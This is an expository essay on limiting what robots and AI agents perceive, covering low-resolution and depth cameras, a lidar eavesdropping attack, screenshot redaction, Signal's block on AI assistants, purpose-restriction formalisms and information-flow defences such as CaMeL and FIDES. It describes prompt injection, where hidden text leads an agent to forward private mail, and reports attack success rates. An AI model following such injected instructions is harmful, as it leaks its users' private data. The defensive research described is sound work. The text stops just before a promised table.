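The most reliable way to limit what a machine perceives is to leave out a sensor. A vacuum cleaner that steers by infrared instead of a camera cannot photograph anyone, even if someone hacks its software, and a buyer can confirm this by looking at it. But the designer has to make this choice before the sale, and for every owner. Someone who later wants the robot to call for help after a fall cannot add a camera.

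Shutters and switches let the owner decide from hour to hour whether a machine can see or hear. They work best when they act on the hardware. Apple's recent laptops, for example, disconnect the microphone electrically when the lid closes, so malicious software cannot turn it back on. A mute button that only sends a request to the operating system protects less, and the red light may not show which kind a device has.

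A shutter on a robot's camera has to be open while the robot works. A motorised shutter could close at the bathroom door, but the robot's own software would have to recognise the bathroom and operate the motor, so an intruder who controlled the software would control the shutter too.

### Coarse pictures and shapes without pictures

If a machine needs a camera, its designers can choose one with very low resolution. Some researchers use colour images of only 16 by 12 pixels. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide faces, such a camera reduces a face to about two pixels by two, or less. Some programs trained to interpret these images can still recognise what people are doing.

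Depth sensors measure how far away each surface is. They record shapes but no colour or print, so a passport on a table appears as a thin rectangle. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label the parts of an indoor scene as chair, table, door and so on by combining a sharp depth image of 640 by 480 pixels with a colour image of 16 by 12.

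On rooms from its training collection, the model scored 72.2 out of 100 for how well its labels overlapped with the correct ones. A different model with full colour images scored 71.2. Depth alone gave 68.4 and coarse colour alone 40.6, so nearly all the useful information came from the shapes. On a second collection, which neither model had trained on, the full-colour model scored 50.6 and the limited model 41.2. Limiting what the machine sees therefore reduces its accuracy mainly in unfamiliar rooms, which include every customer's home at first.

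The researchers also sent a real robot to look for two chairs, two tables, a sofa and a door. It found five of the six, missing a chair, and proposed two invalid destinations. Such errors are tolerable if the robot can look again, but less so if it is carrying something it could spill.

To test privacy, the researchers photographed credit cards, passports, private chats and faces. Text-reading software recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from the ordinary photographs and none from the depth images, the coarse colour images or the model's sharpened versions of them. Another model identified hair colour, eye colour and glasses with 95% accuracy from the ordinary photographs and 0% from the depth or coarse images.

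The zero score for appearance probably means that the model declined to answer, since a program that guessed whether people wore glasses would often be right. The images may still have contained information about appearance. The study also did not test whether software could tell people apart by build or walk, which a sharp depth image preserves. The researchers simulated the coarse camera by shrinking ordinary photographs, and they plan to repeat the work with a real low-resolution sensor.

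Even with a coarse camera, someone has to supply detailed images for training. The model learned from full-colour recordings of 1,201 indoor scenes how to interpret coarse pictures. The camera protects the customer, but a manufacturer that wants it to work well in homes will still need people like iRobot's testers to supply such recordings.

Event cameras limit perception by having each pixel report only changes in brightness, so a motionless room produces almost no data while a moving hand produces a burst. This suits fast robots. The raw output resembles a flickering outline, but in 2019 Henri Rebecq and colleagues showed that a neural network could reconstruct convincing greyscale video from it. Event cameras may therefore protect privacy less than their raw output suggests, because data that people cannot interpret by eye may still hold most of a picture.

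### A face at three metres and at arm's length

A low-resolution camera hides less detail the closer it is to its subject. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 2 × distance × tan 45°, which is twice its distance from the scene because tan 45° is 1. At 3 metres, it covers a width of 6 metres. A face 0.16 metres wide fills 0.16/6, or 2.7%, of that width, which is about 51 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide and about 4 in one 160 pixels wide. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

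| Width of the image | Face at 3 m | Face at 1 m | Face at 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels | 51 pixels | 154 pixels | 614 pixels |
| 160 pixels | 4 pixels | 13 pixels | 51 pixels |
| 16 pixels | under 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |

The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, an international standard for surveillance cameras, recommends 250 pixels per metre (40 across this face) for identifying a person and 25 pixels per metre (4 across the face) for detecting that someone is present. A 160-pixel camera fixed to the wall 3 metres away therefore does roughly what a privacy-minded designer would want, since it shows that someone is there but not who it is.

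The limit fails when the same camera is on a robot, because the robot can move closer. At 0.25 metres, as when the robot leans over someone in bed, the face spans 51 pixels, as it did for the sharp camera across the room. Coming 12 times closer cancels a 12-fold cut in resolution. Holding the face to 4 pixels at that distance would require an image only about 13 pixels wide, which is close to the 16 that roboticists have been trying.

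A rule that caps a camera's resolution, like the 1080p limit proposed for home robots in China, therefore does little to limit how much detail a machine can capture if it can approach people. Regulators could instead cap the number of pixels per metre at the closest distance the machine can reach. An inspector could test that with a ruler and a printed chart.

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*. Two-thirds would not let a robot scan everything in their private spaces clearly, and most preferred a camera that captures little detail to one that takes a sharp picture and blurs it afterwards.

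In a second survey, 149 people looked at images taken as a robot approached faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. They chose the highest resolution at which an image seemed to contain no private information. The most common choice was 32 by 32 pixels at more than 3 metres and 16 by 16 at about 1 metre. Within half a metre, choices clustered at 16 by 16 and 8 by 8. A vision model classified private content as recognisable in 20% of the 32-by-32 images at the start of the approach and 60% at the end. The participants were mostly young adults looking at still pictures, so the exact thresholds matter less than the trend towards lower resolutions at closer range.

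The researchers propose that a robot lower its colour resolution as it approaches something private, at distances the user can adjust. This keeps more detail for finding the sofa from across the room. But it requires a camera that can take sharp pictures and relies on software to reduce the resolution, so it gives up the main advantage of a coarse sensor. It also removes detail at close range, where a robot with hands needs it. Liu and colleagues want humanoid robots to have high-resolution depth sensing between 0.3 and 1 metre, for handling objects precisely. The depth sensor could supply shape while the colour image stays coarse, which would allow both privacy and precise handling, except in tasks that need a sharp image, such as reading the label on a medicine bottle.

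### Speech from a laser rangefinder

A depth sensor may also pick up things its designers never intended it to. Many robot vacuum cleaners map rooms with lidar, a spinning laser that measures distances. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly, which changes the laser light they reflect. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) modified a commercial vacuum cleaner to keep its laser on one object, such as a rubbish bin near a computer's loudspeaker, and analysed the reflections.

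The signal was too poor for anyone to listen to as speech, so the researchers trained software to choose among known possibilities. It picked the correct spoken digit out of ten about 91% of the time. It distinguished male from female speakers 96% of the time and picked the right speaker out of ten 67.5% of the time. With 20 seconds of sound, it could also usually identify which of ten news programmes' theme tunes was playing.

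These figures come from favourable conditions, with the bin 20 centimetres from a fairly loud speaker. Accuracy fell to 48% with the least suitable object, and an attacker would also need to break into the robot and obtain training recordings. Few households need to worry about this attack, and thieves have easier ways to get card numbers. But it weakens the seemingly safe claim that a machine without a microphone cannot pick up a conversation.

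It also shows how to limit the sensor better. The vacuum's laser normally switched off when it stopped spinning. The researchers bypassed this cut-off with an extra circuit, and noted that an attacker could change the sensor's firmware instead. If the manufacturer had fixed the cut-off in hardware and let the sensor release only distances, never the brightness of the reflections, a remote intruder would have had nothing to analyse. So a buyer needs to know which signals leave a sensor as well as which sensors a device contains.

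### Redaction on the chip and on the device

Some image sensors contain a small processor, so the picture can stay inside the chip. Sony's IMX500, announced in 2020, can output a description, such as a count of the people in view, instead of an image. A shop that wants to count visitors loses nothing by this. But the chip can also be set to output ordinary pictures, so its advantage over a normal camera depends on who can change the settings.

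Most redaction happens one step later, on the machine's main computer. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes software that conceals objects in a robot's camera feed according to a formal privacy specification and leaves the rest of the scene for the robot to use. Its privacy success ratio averaged 0.97 across videos of different lengths and 0.94 across specifications of different complexity. Those results are good for a live feed that a remote operator glances at, but less so for an archive, because one clear frame is enough to identify somebody and a patient searcher will find it.

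Redaction after capture also leaves a sharp image in the machine for a moment. Huang, Daniel and colleagues warn that private content may remain in processing buffers, where an intruder on a networked robot could reach it. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025) gives this as a reason for limiting detail at capture. The Ecovacs intruder watched homes live, so the images needed to exist only for a moment.

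The last option is to process everything on the device and release only the results. A fall detector can send "someone has fallen in the kitchen" and delete the video. This preserves the most function because the software works with full detail, but the device needs a powerful enough processor. Privacy then depends on what the results reveal. The medicine-fetching robot could keep every image on board and still reveal its owner's illness if it uploaded its movement log.

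### Permission for a hand without the video

A phone usually prompts its user to allow or deny an app access to the camera, and an app with access receives everything in view. In 2013, Suman Jana and colleagues proposed more specific permissions in "Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications with Recognizers". The operating system withholds the video from apps and runs "recognizers", programs that each extract one kind of object. An app that responds to gestures requests hand data and receives the hand's position many times a second, without any video of the room behind it.

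The team examined 87 applications and found that four recognizers would serve nearly all of them. That is encouraging because permissions become useless if every app needs its own exception. They also built "privacy goggles", which show users the scene as the application would receive it, for example as a stick figure on a blank background. This view is easier to understand than a paragraph of legal terms.

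The same year, Jana, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov described a related system in "A Scanner Darkly". Many vision programs use a shared library of functions to find edges, faces or moving objects. The researchers altered the library so that a program could run these operations on an image without reading its pixels. Twenty existing programs ran with few or no changes, and most worked as well as before.

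Both systems protect the owner from untrusted apps but do less for bystanders, who have no say over what the owner permits. In "World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing" (2014), Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed attaching the rules to places and objects. A sign on a bathroom door could make camera glasses stop recording, and a person could carry a marker that removes them from the video. A trusted part of the operating system reads the sign or marker and edits what apps receive. The camera still has to see the sign, and manufacturers have to agree on signs and honour them. Bystanders who haven't heard of the system get no protection unless it hides people by default.

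Recent robot designs use the idea of recognizers without the name. In the experiment by Huang, Daniel and colleagues, the navigation program worked from a map of labelled furniture, never from a sharp colour photograph. Such a map should be enough for a task like "go to the sofa". Choosing recognizers is harder for a household robot that takes open-ended instructions. Nobody can list in advance the ones needed to "tidy up whatever looks out of place", and a general model that plans from images has to be given them.

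Headsets, the closest thing to camera glasses that has a large app market, have been moving toward giving apps camera images. Early apps for Meta's Quest could track a user's hands but could not get the images. In 2025 Meta began letting developers use the cameras on its newer Quest headsets if the wearer agreed. Developers had asked for this because a fixed set of percepts cannot support, for example, an app that reads a manual and explains which screw to turn.

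A narrow percept can reveal a lot too. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues used recordings of head and hand movements, without camera images, from more than 50,000 players of a virtual reality game. After training on five minutes of data per player, their software identified the right person out of the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73% from 10 seconds. Hand positions might also reveal a tremor, so data from an app with permission only for hands could suggest Parkinson's disease as well as the planning log did.

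Reducing the detail helps here, as it does with images. A program that turns pages needs a signal when the user swipes left, perhaps once a minute, rather than the hand's position 60 times a second. The permission should specify which percept an app receives, how often and how precisely.

### What a screen-reading agent needs to see

The same choices apply to a software agent that works from screenshots. Having the agent use a service's programming interface instead is equivalent to leaving out the sensor. If the service has no such interface, the owner can confine the agent to one window. An agent booking a train ticket would then not see an email open in the next window. But if the railway emailed a confirmation code, the agent couldn't read it, and the owner would have to step in.

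Redacting screenshots lets the agent keep its view of the whole screen. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this protects phone users. They planted 2,960 pieces of private information about 50 invented people in screenshots from 16 apps, then asked several models to extract the information and build a profile of each person. A small model on the user's side marked and blurred sensitive parts of the screenshots before they went to a larger model.

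The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, the model that extracted the most. The last column gives the relative fall in correct actions for four phone agents using the same altered screenshots.

| Treatment of screenshots | Private items recognised | Profile details correct | Fall in agents' correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 69.5% | None |
| Blur sensitive regions coarsely | 69.1% | 57.9% | 27–34% |
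| Blur individual screen elements | 53.8% | 45.1% | 15–20% |
| Blur individual elements, except those the task needs | 57.1% | 47.2% | 6–10% |

Coarse blurring left more private information readable and hid more of what the agents needed. Leaving the elements relevant to the task untouched reduced privacy a little but preserved much of the performance, which seems a good trade. The paper's summary makes the results look somewhat better than the data do. It reports a reduction in profiling of "up to 58%" for a performance loss of about 8%, but the 58% comes from the stricter treatment, tested on the weakest model, and the 8% from the milder one. For GPT-5-mini, the milder treatment cut successful profiling by about a third.

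A small drop in the share of correct actions can also lead to a larger drop in completed tasks. The best agent chose the right action 94.3% of the time on untouched screenshots and 88.4% with the milder blurring. If every error ruined the task and errors were independent, its chance of completing ten steps would fall from about 56% to 29%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller than this, but still larger than the per-step difference of 5.9 percentage points.

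In experiments reported in *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), researchers masked private information in every screenshot while an agent carried out tasks on Android. The agent's success rate fell at every level of sensitivity, because an agent often needs private information to do its task, such as a delivery address it has to check. Letting the agent see the private information that the task required helped, but the software that detected private information made mistakes, so the agent still did worse than one with a full view.

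The researchers therefore also tried replacing real values with plausible false ones. An agent can fill in a form just as well with an invented card number, provided a trusted program on the phone restores the real number before payment. This is probably the most promising method for names, numbers and addresses, but it fails when the agent has to reason about the value itself, for instance to decide whether the delivery address is in the right city.

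### An app that refuses to be read

Apps can also resist being read by AI assistants. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, protects messages as they travel between phones, but each phone must decrypt them to display them. Klosowski (2026) explains in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Apple and Google released assistants in 2026 that can read the display, under the names "Onscreen Awareness" and "Intelligent Screen Context". Such an assistant can read the messages without breaking any encryption.

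*By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) described how Signal's Windows app blacked out its own window in screenshots to keep chats out of Microsoft Recall, which captured the screen every few seconds. On 20 November 2026, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, announced similar protection for phones in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*.

*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) reports that the protection differs by system. On iPhones running iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots of its chats by default. On Android, it starts blocking them when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, because on many Android phones a constant block would make users' own screenshots fail with no explanation. A user can turn the protection off when a prompt appears, and the prompt then does not reappear for 90 days. Signal's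 Mac app lacks this protection because its developers found no reliable way to block screenshots there.

Signal's block on screen capture also stops people from taking screenshots, whether to keep a recipe or to document a threat, unless they switch it off. Signal blocks all capture because operating systems do not give apps a way to refuse only AI access. Whittaker wants them to offer one that covers files and notifications as well as the screen. Signal's block does not stop an agent from reading stored files, and she says other companies' agents often gain access through accessibility settings, which exist to help disabled people use their phones. An app that blocked access through those settings might also block a blind user's screen reader.

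Apple already does this partly, by letting users of iOS 27.2 and macOS 27 choose apps that Siri may not read. Google only lets users turn off automatic screen reading for all apps at once. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises "explicit user control", data protection and transparency. But giving the phone's user control does little for the friend who wrote the messages. If one member of a group chat uses a Mac or turns off Signal's protection, an assistant may read what everybody wrote. The friend is a bystander, much like the guest in a home with a robot.

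Signal's block resembles Roesner's bathroom sign in that the rule comes from the thing being viewed, and the machine viewing it has to comply. The block works on iPhones because Apple's system enforces it on screenshots. Roesner's sign, which has no software of its own, would need the same support from the makers of glasses and robots.

### Would a machine that sees less hit someone?

The main objection to perception limits is that they can make a machine physically unsafe. Liu and colleagues say a humanoid must sense well enough to coexist safely with people, with coverage comparable to human senses. Feng and colleagues describe how false laser signals can impair a machine's obstacle detection and lead to collisions if nothing catches the failure. A robot with both a camera and a depth sensor can check one against the other. If its designers remove the camera for privacy, a fault in the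 depth sensor may go unnoticed until the robot hits something.

None of the experiments with coarse cameras settles this, because they measured labelling and navigation, not collisions. The model that combined depth with coarse colour took 0.37 seconds per image. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, so a robot would need a separate, faster system for emergency stops, which can be as simple as the laser scanners on older factory robots.

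The objection is more serious when a machine has to predict what people will do. The South Korean developers who asked for unblurred video wanted to know where pedestrians were looking, which a coarse image would hide. For a car in traffic, losing that information might lead to deaths. A slow, light vacuum cleaner that misjudges someone's foot does little harm, so the argument for giving it a sharp camera is based on convenience.

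Advocates of sharp sensors reply that a machine can use detail without recording it. A car can estimate where a pedestrian is looking, decide whether to brake, and overwrite the image within a fraction of a second. This answers most of the safety objection, and it is probably the only acceptable answer for fast machines. But an intruder could still watch the live feed, and the manufacturer would get no images of the car's errors. Volunteers and paid test drivers could provide some of these images, though they won't encounter every unusual situation that a million customers do.

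The promise not to record is more credible if designers put the two jobs on separate computers. Full-detail images would go only to a processor that controls the brakes and has no network connection, while the rest of the machine would receive a list of obstacles and their positions. An update to the cloud software could not then turn the safety camera into a recorder. This separation adds hardware costs and makes faults harder to trace. If one computer has to do both jobs, protection depends on its software, on labels that restrict where the data may go, and on some proof to outsiders, such as attestation, that the machine runs the software its maker describes.

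## How can a purpose limit be built into an agent?

A robot with one computer has its full camera image in memory whenever it moves, so its software has to restrict the image's use to the permitted purposes. The instruction "Use this only to fetch things" is clear enough for a human helper, but a program needs a test it can run. That test is hard to write because a single upload can help both to complete the owner's errand and to develop the manufacturer's next product.

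### When an action is for a purpose

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) propose that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. They reject judging an action by whether it helped to achieve the purpose, because a doctor who orders a test that finds nothing has still ordered it for treatment.

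Most people seem to judge the purpose of an action by the plan behind it rather than by how it turns out. Researchers asked 187 people about a hospital that may share patients' records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the only aim was to cut costs but the patient got better anyway, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The scenarios stated what the case worker was planning, which an auditor rarely knows.

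To turn plans into something a computer can check, the researchers use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions
- a function t(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s
- a reward r(s, a) that scores how well action a in state s serves the purpose
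- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Each purpose has its own reward function. A strategy picks one action for every state, and the value of a state under that strategy is

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

where a is the action the strategy picks and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of what follows. An optimal strategy gives every state the highest value it can have. An action can be for a purpose only if some optimal strategy for that purpose includes it. The definition also throws out strategies that carry on with pointless actions when an equally good one would have stopped.

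In the researchers' example, a doctor takes an X-ray, which shows the problem 90% of the time. Otherwise the patient needs a further test at a private practice the doctor owns, and that test succeeds 80% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, diagnosing from a clear X-ray is worth 12, but sending it to the practice first is worth only 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending a clear X-ray is therefore never part of an optimal plan for treatment, and an auditor who sees in the log that one was sent has found a violation. Sending an unclear X-ray is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, which is more than doing nothing, so it can be for treatment.

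The same reasoning applies to the medicine-fetching robot's log. Uploading the log after the owner has the bottle doesn't help with the errand. It may not hinder the errand either, but the rule against pointless actions excludes it, so the upload is not for the purpose of fetching the medicine.

### One action, several purposes

A doctor who cared only about the practice's fees would also send the unclear X-ray. The log would look the same, so the auditor could not tell whether the purpose was treatment or profit. The same problem could arise with a robot's manufacturer. If the robot lacks the computing power to plan a route by itself, the best plan for fetching does include sending images to a cloud model. A company that wanted footage for training might design the robot with that limitation.

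The type of rule therefore determines whether an audit can prove compliance or a violation. Under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment, an audit can prove a violation but never compliance, since a permitted action may have had a forbidden motive. Under a rule against sharing for profit, an audit can prove only compliance, by showing that no profit-seeking plan would include the action.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, a 2011 report by the same researchers, describes a further problem with plans that have several aims. Suppose an owner asks a robot to fetch medicine and check the windows on the way. The best route for both jobs together may not be the best for either one alone, so an auditor who tests one purpose at a time would wrongly flag it. The definition also assumes a competent planner, so an auditor can't distinguish a robot that takes an unnecessary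 photograph through poor planning from one that takes it for some other purpose.

Someone also has to build the model, and there is no agreed reward function for "fetch my medicine". A simplified example about doctors reading patients' records had 16,250 states, and each audit took between four and 70 minutes on a small laptop. Computers have improved since, but a household has far more states.

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with information that an agent receives but may not use. In one example, an advertising network has promised to ignore visitors' gender. Its first advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, its second scores 7 with everyone, and its third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. To comply, the network must plan as if its database gave the same answer for men and women. It then expects an average of 6 from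 the first or third advertisement and 7 from the second, so it shows the second. If its log records that it showed the first, it either used gender or planned badly.

An auditor of a human organisation can only compare its behaviour with what a planner who didn't know a particular fact would have done. Engineers control what a software agent's planner receives, so they can withhold that fact instead of leaving an auditor to guess at motives.

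### Access by role, and why it isn't enough

Databases have long had a simple form of purpose limit. In Ji-Won Byun and colleagues' design for purpose-based access control, an administrator assigns permitted purposes to each record and each role. A nurse's role might be labeled "treatment" and a clerk's "billing", and the database releases a record when its purposes match the role's. The same check on a robot would give camera images to the navigation program but not to the advertising program.

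Tschantz and colleagues point out that this scheme doesn't specify which purposes a role should have, or stop someone with access from using the record for something else. For example, the navigation program could save its images in a folder that the upload program reads. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, tie purposes to sequences of steps instead. A robot could then open the medicine list only between a request for medicine and its delivery. This rule is stricter, but someone still has to decide which sequences belong to which purpose. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) criticizes most research for treating purposes as opaque labels with little or no meaning. With such labels, a program that gives its purpose as "fetch" gets every permission attached to that word.

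Information-flow labels deal with the shared folder. The system labels data when they arrive, applies the same label to everything computed from the data, and checks the label before each action that could matter. Programs can copy and transform the data freely, as long as nothing leaves for a purpose that the label excludes.

### The medicine robot with labels

Suppose each label lists the purposes that the data may serve. A video frame carries {navigate, fetch}, because the robot needs it to steer and to find things. The owner's medicine list carries {fetch, remind}. To find the right bottle, the software compares the frame with the list. The answer, "second shelf, on the left", depends on both, so it may serve only the purposes that both allow:

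{navigate, fetch} ∩ {fetch, remind} = {fetch}

Three programs now ask for the bottle's position.

| Request | Is the purpose in {fetch}? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The arm wants to pick up the bottle, for "fetch" | Yes | Allowed |
| The reminder program wants to mention the shelf, for "remind" | No | Blocked, though it may still read the medicine list |
| The upload program wants to send the position to the maker, for "improve products" | No | Blocked |

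The planning log also inherits {fetch}, because the software computed the movements from the bottle's position. Unlike the face blur, the label protects the log, even if nobody has realised that the movements reveal Parkinson's disease. That partly answers PCAST's worry that nobody knows in advance which data will turn out to be sensitive.

The check works only if the system can identify the purpose of each action. If repair logs and training footage go to the same server, the robot can't distinguish a permitted upload from a forbidden one. The manufacturer could give each purpose its own address, but its own computers would then have to keep following those purpose labels. The software also can't decide whether a new purpose is legally compatible with an old one, so a person has to make that judgement and write it into the labels.

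### When labels block too much

Combining data under this rule can only remove purposes. Suppose the robot's floor map may be used for {navigate, clean} and the bottle's position only for {fetch}. The path to the bottle depends on both, and {navigate, clean} ∩ {fetch} is empty, so the robot may not drive to the bottle even though it has the bottle's position.

Adding "fetch" to the map's label solves that case. Other cases need someone to remove a restriction deliberately, which computer scientists call declassification. If a motor overheats during the errand, the error message inherits the label {fetch}, so an engineer can't receive it for repairs, even though "motor 3 too hot" reveals nothing about medicine. The manufacturer could write a small trusted program that reads the log and releases one of 20 fixed fault codes under the label {repair}. Each code carries at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3)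 bits of information, far too little for a diagnosis.

Small releases that each look harmless can still reveal a lot together. Thirty daily yes-or-no answers to "did the robot fetch medicine today?" can distinguish more than a billion patterns (2³⁰), and may reveal a prescription timetable. A sensible rule would limit the total information released over months as well as the size of each message.

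A company can also use any such exception to loosen a purpose limit. Schneier predicted that companies would gradually relax use rules once they had the data. In a system with labels, they would do this by adding permitted purposes or exceptions, which are at least short enough for an auditor to read.

### Labels across a company's servers

Meta's 2024 engineering post "How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale" describes a system of this kind for the company's own data centres. Meta first relied on checks at individual points in its code, but these became hard to maintain as data spread between systems. It then built Policy Zones, which apply information-flow control. Engineers annotate a data source with the rules that govern it. When a program reads from that source, the system follows the data and stops the program from writing it anywhere with incompatible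 rules.

Meta's system first runs in a mode that only logs violations, so that engineers can deal with the flows it finds before Meta turns on blocking. They can annotate the destination, block the flow, or reclassify the data, which is Meta's version of declassification. This staged approach is probably unavoidable in a company with so much old code, but forbidden flows continue while engineers work through them.

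In 2025 Meta published a second post that used its AI glasses as the example and traced data from wearers' interactions through to model training. By Meta's account, then, the method has been applied to data from a worn camera. Labels can enforce only the limits that the company chooses. They would not have kept wearers' pictures from the reviewers at Sama, because Meta permitted the use of data for reviewing the assistant's answers.

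### CaMeL and FIDES

Designers of AI agents adopted labels mainly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. For example, an agent summarising a mailbox might follow a hidden instruction to forward the owner's private mail. Training a model to resist such instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that it will. A label check runs outside the model, so it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

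CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses two language models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but can't change the program (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the system checks that record before it uses a tool such as email. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and error handling still make it hard to prove where information will go before a program runs.

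*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data with who may read it and whether its source is trustworthy. Labels combine by the same rule as in the robot example. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES also hides untrusted results from its planning model, which receives a name such as "email 1" instead of the text and can pass that name to a tool. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the hidden text, and its answers can be limited to yes or no if necessary.

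The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its label checks off, and never with the checks on. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
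|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text restored much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the model handled the hidden values badly. These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and today's models should do better. Some of the loss will remain however good the model is, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids.

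CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss on the same benchmark, where it completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such designs at up to 30%, citing both systems. They also think the usual comparison is unfair, because the benchmark counts an undefended agent's tasks as if someone had approved every step, while in practice the agent has to ask a person before doing anything risky.

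Neither system's labels name purposes. A list of permitted readers can keep a robot's log from an insurer, but if the manufacturer may read the log for repairs, the list can't keep it from the manufacturer's training team. Anupam Datta suggested that Nissenbaum add use to her theory, and adding it to these labels would fill the same gap. Engineers could do this without changing the arithmetic, but they would have to assign a purpose to every tool.

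FIDES also restricts only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the data from its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would block nearly everything an agent does after reading a secret. The gap is serious for a robot, because people can watch it move. A neighbour who sees it go to the medicine cupboard four times a day could guess that someone in the house is taking medication, even though no labelled data has reached the neighbour.

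### Later designs for agents

Much of the work in 2026 tried to make label checks less disruptive. Kolluri and colleagues tell their agent, PRUDENTIA, the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask its user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The researchers decided not to let users lift secrecy for a whole piece of data at once, because whether it's right to share a private fact depends on the situation.

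*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds the checks into the programming language used to write the agent's actions. A helper model can use tools without restriction until it reads untrusted data. In May, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. That would be the wrong default for a robot, because if someone forgot to label a new camera, the system would treat its pictures as public.

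*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where an agent can run any program and nobody can predict what the program will do. FLOWSH monitors which files a command reads and holds back the command's file changes until it has checked them. It checks messages to other computers before sending them, because it can't take them back. On office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On programming tasks, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5 and completion by 9.7 points.

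Asking users for approval less often may also improve safety. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The approach suits a robot less well, because many of a robot's actions, like sent messages, can't be undone the way file changes can. For example, a robot can't take back a diagnosis it has read aloud in front of a visitor.

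All these agent experiments used text, files and commands, but researchers had earlier labelled sensor data on phones. In 2010 William Enck and colleagues presented TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that used labels to track data from sources including the location sensor, camera and microphone. They ran 30 popular apps on it and found that 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. TaintDroid reported such flows but did not block them.

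A phone's location always has the same meaning, so it is easy to label. An email lists its sender and recipients, so an agent can make a reasonable first guess about who may read it. A camera frame doesn't come with a list of what it shows, so software has to inspect it for something like a prescription before attaching a precise label. The alternative is to label everything by the room where the robot recorded it.

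### Privacy levels for a whole robot

Fan and colleagues take roughly that approach in SPINE, their proposed framework for applying privacy restrictions throughout a robot's operation. It has four levels: public (such as a park), internal (an office corridor), confidential (a private office) and restricted (a bathroom). As with the labels, the strictest input determines the level for the whole robot. If any stage of the robot's work meets a condition for a higher level, the whole robot moves up to that level and stays there until the condition has gone or someone has audited it.

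Each level changes several stages at once. At the confidential level, the robot replaces the names of medicines in its instructions with general categories, hides documents it doesn't need, goes around private areas and keeps its encrypted logs only for the session. At the restricted level, it processes commands on board, may cut off the camera, points its other sensors away from places like the bed, and wipes its working memory after the task. These rules would cover the medicine robot's log as well as its pictures.

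The researchers tested only a small part of this. They had a navigation program follow written directions through simulated buildings while they pixelated its camera images more and more coarsely. The table shows how often the program reached its destination and, in brackets, a score that also penalises detours.

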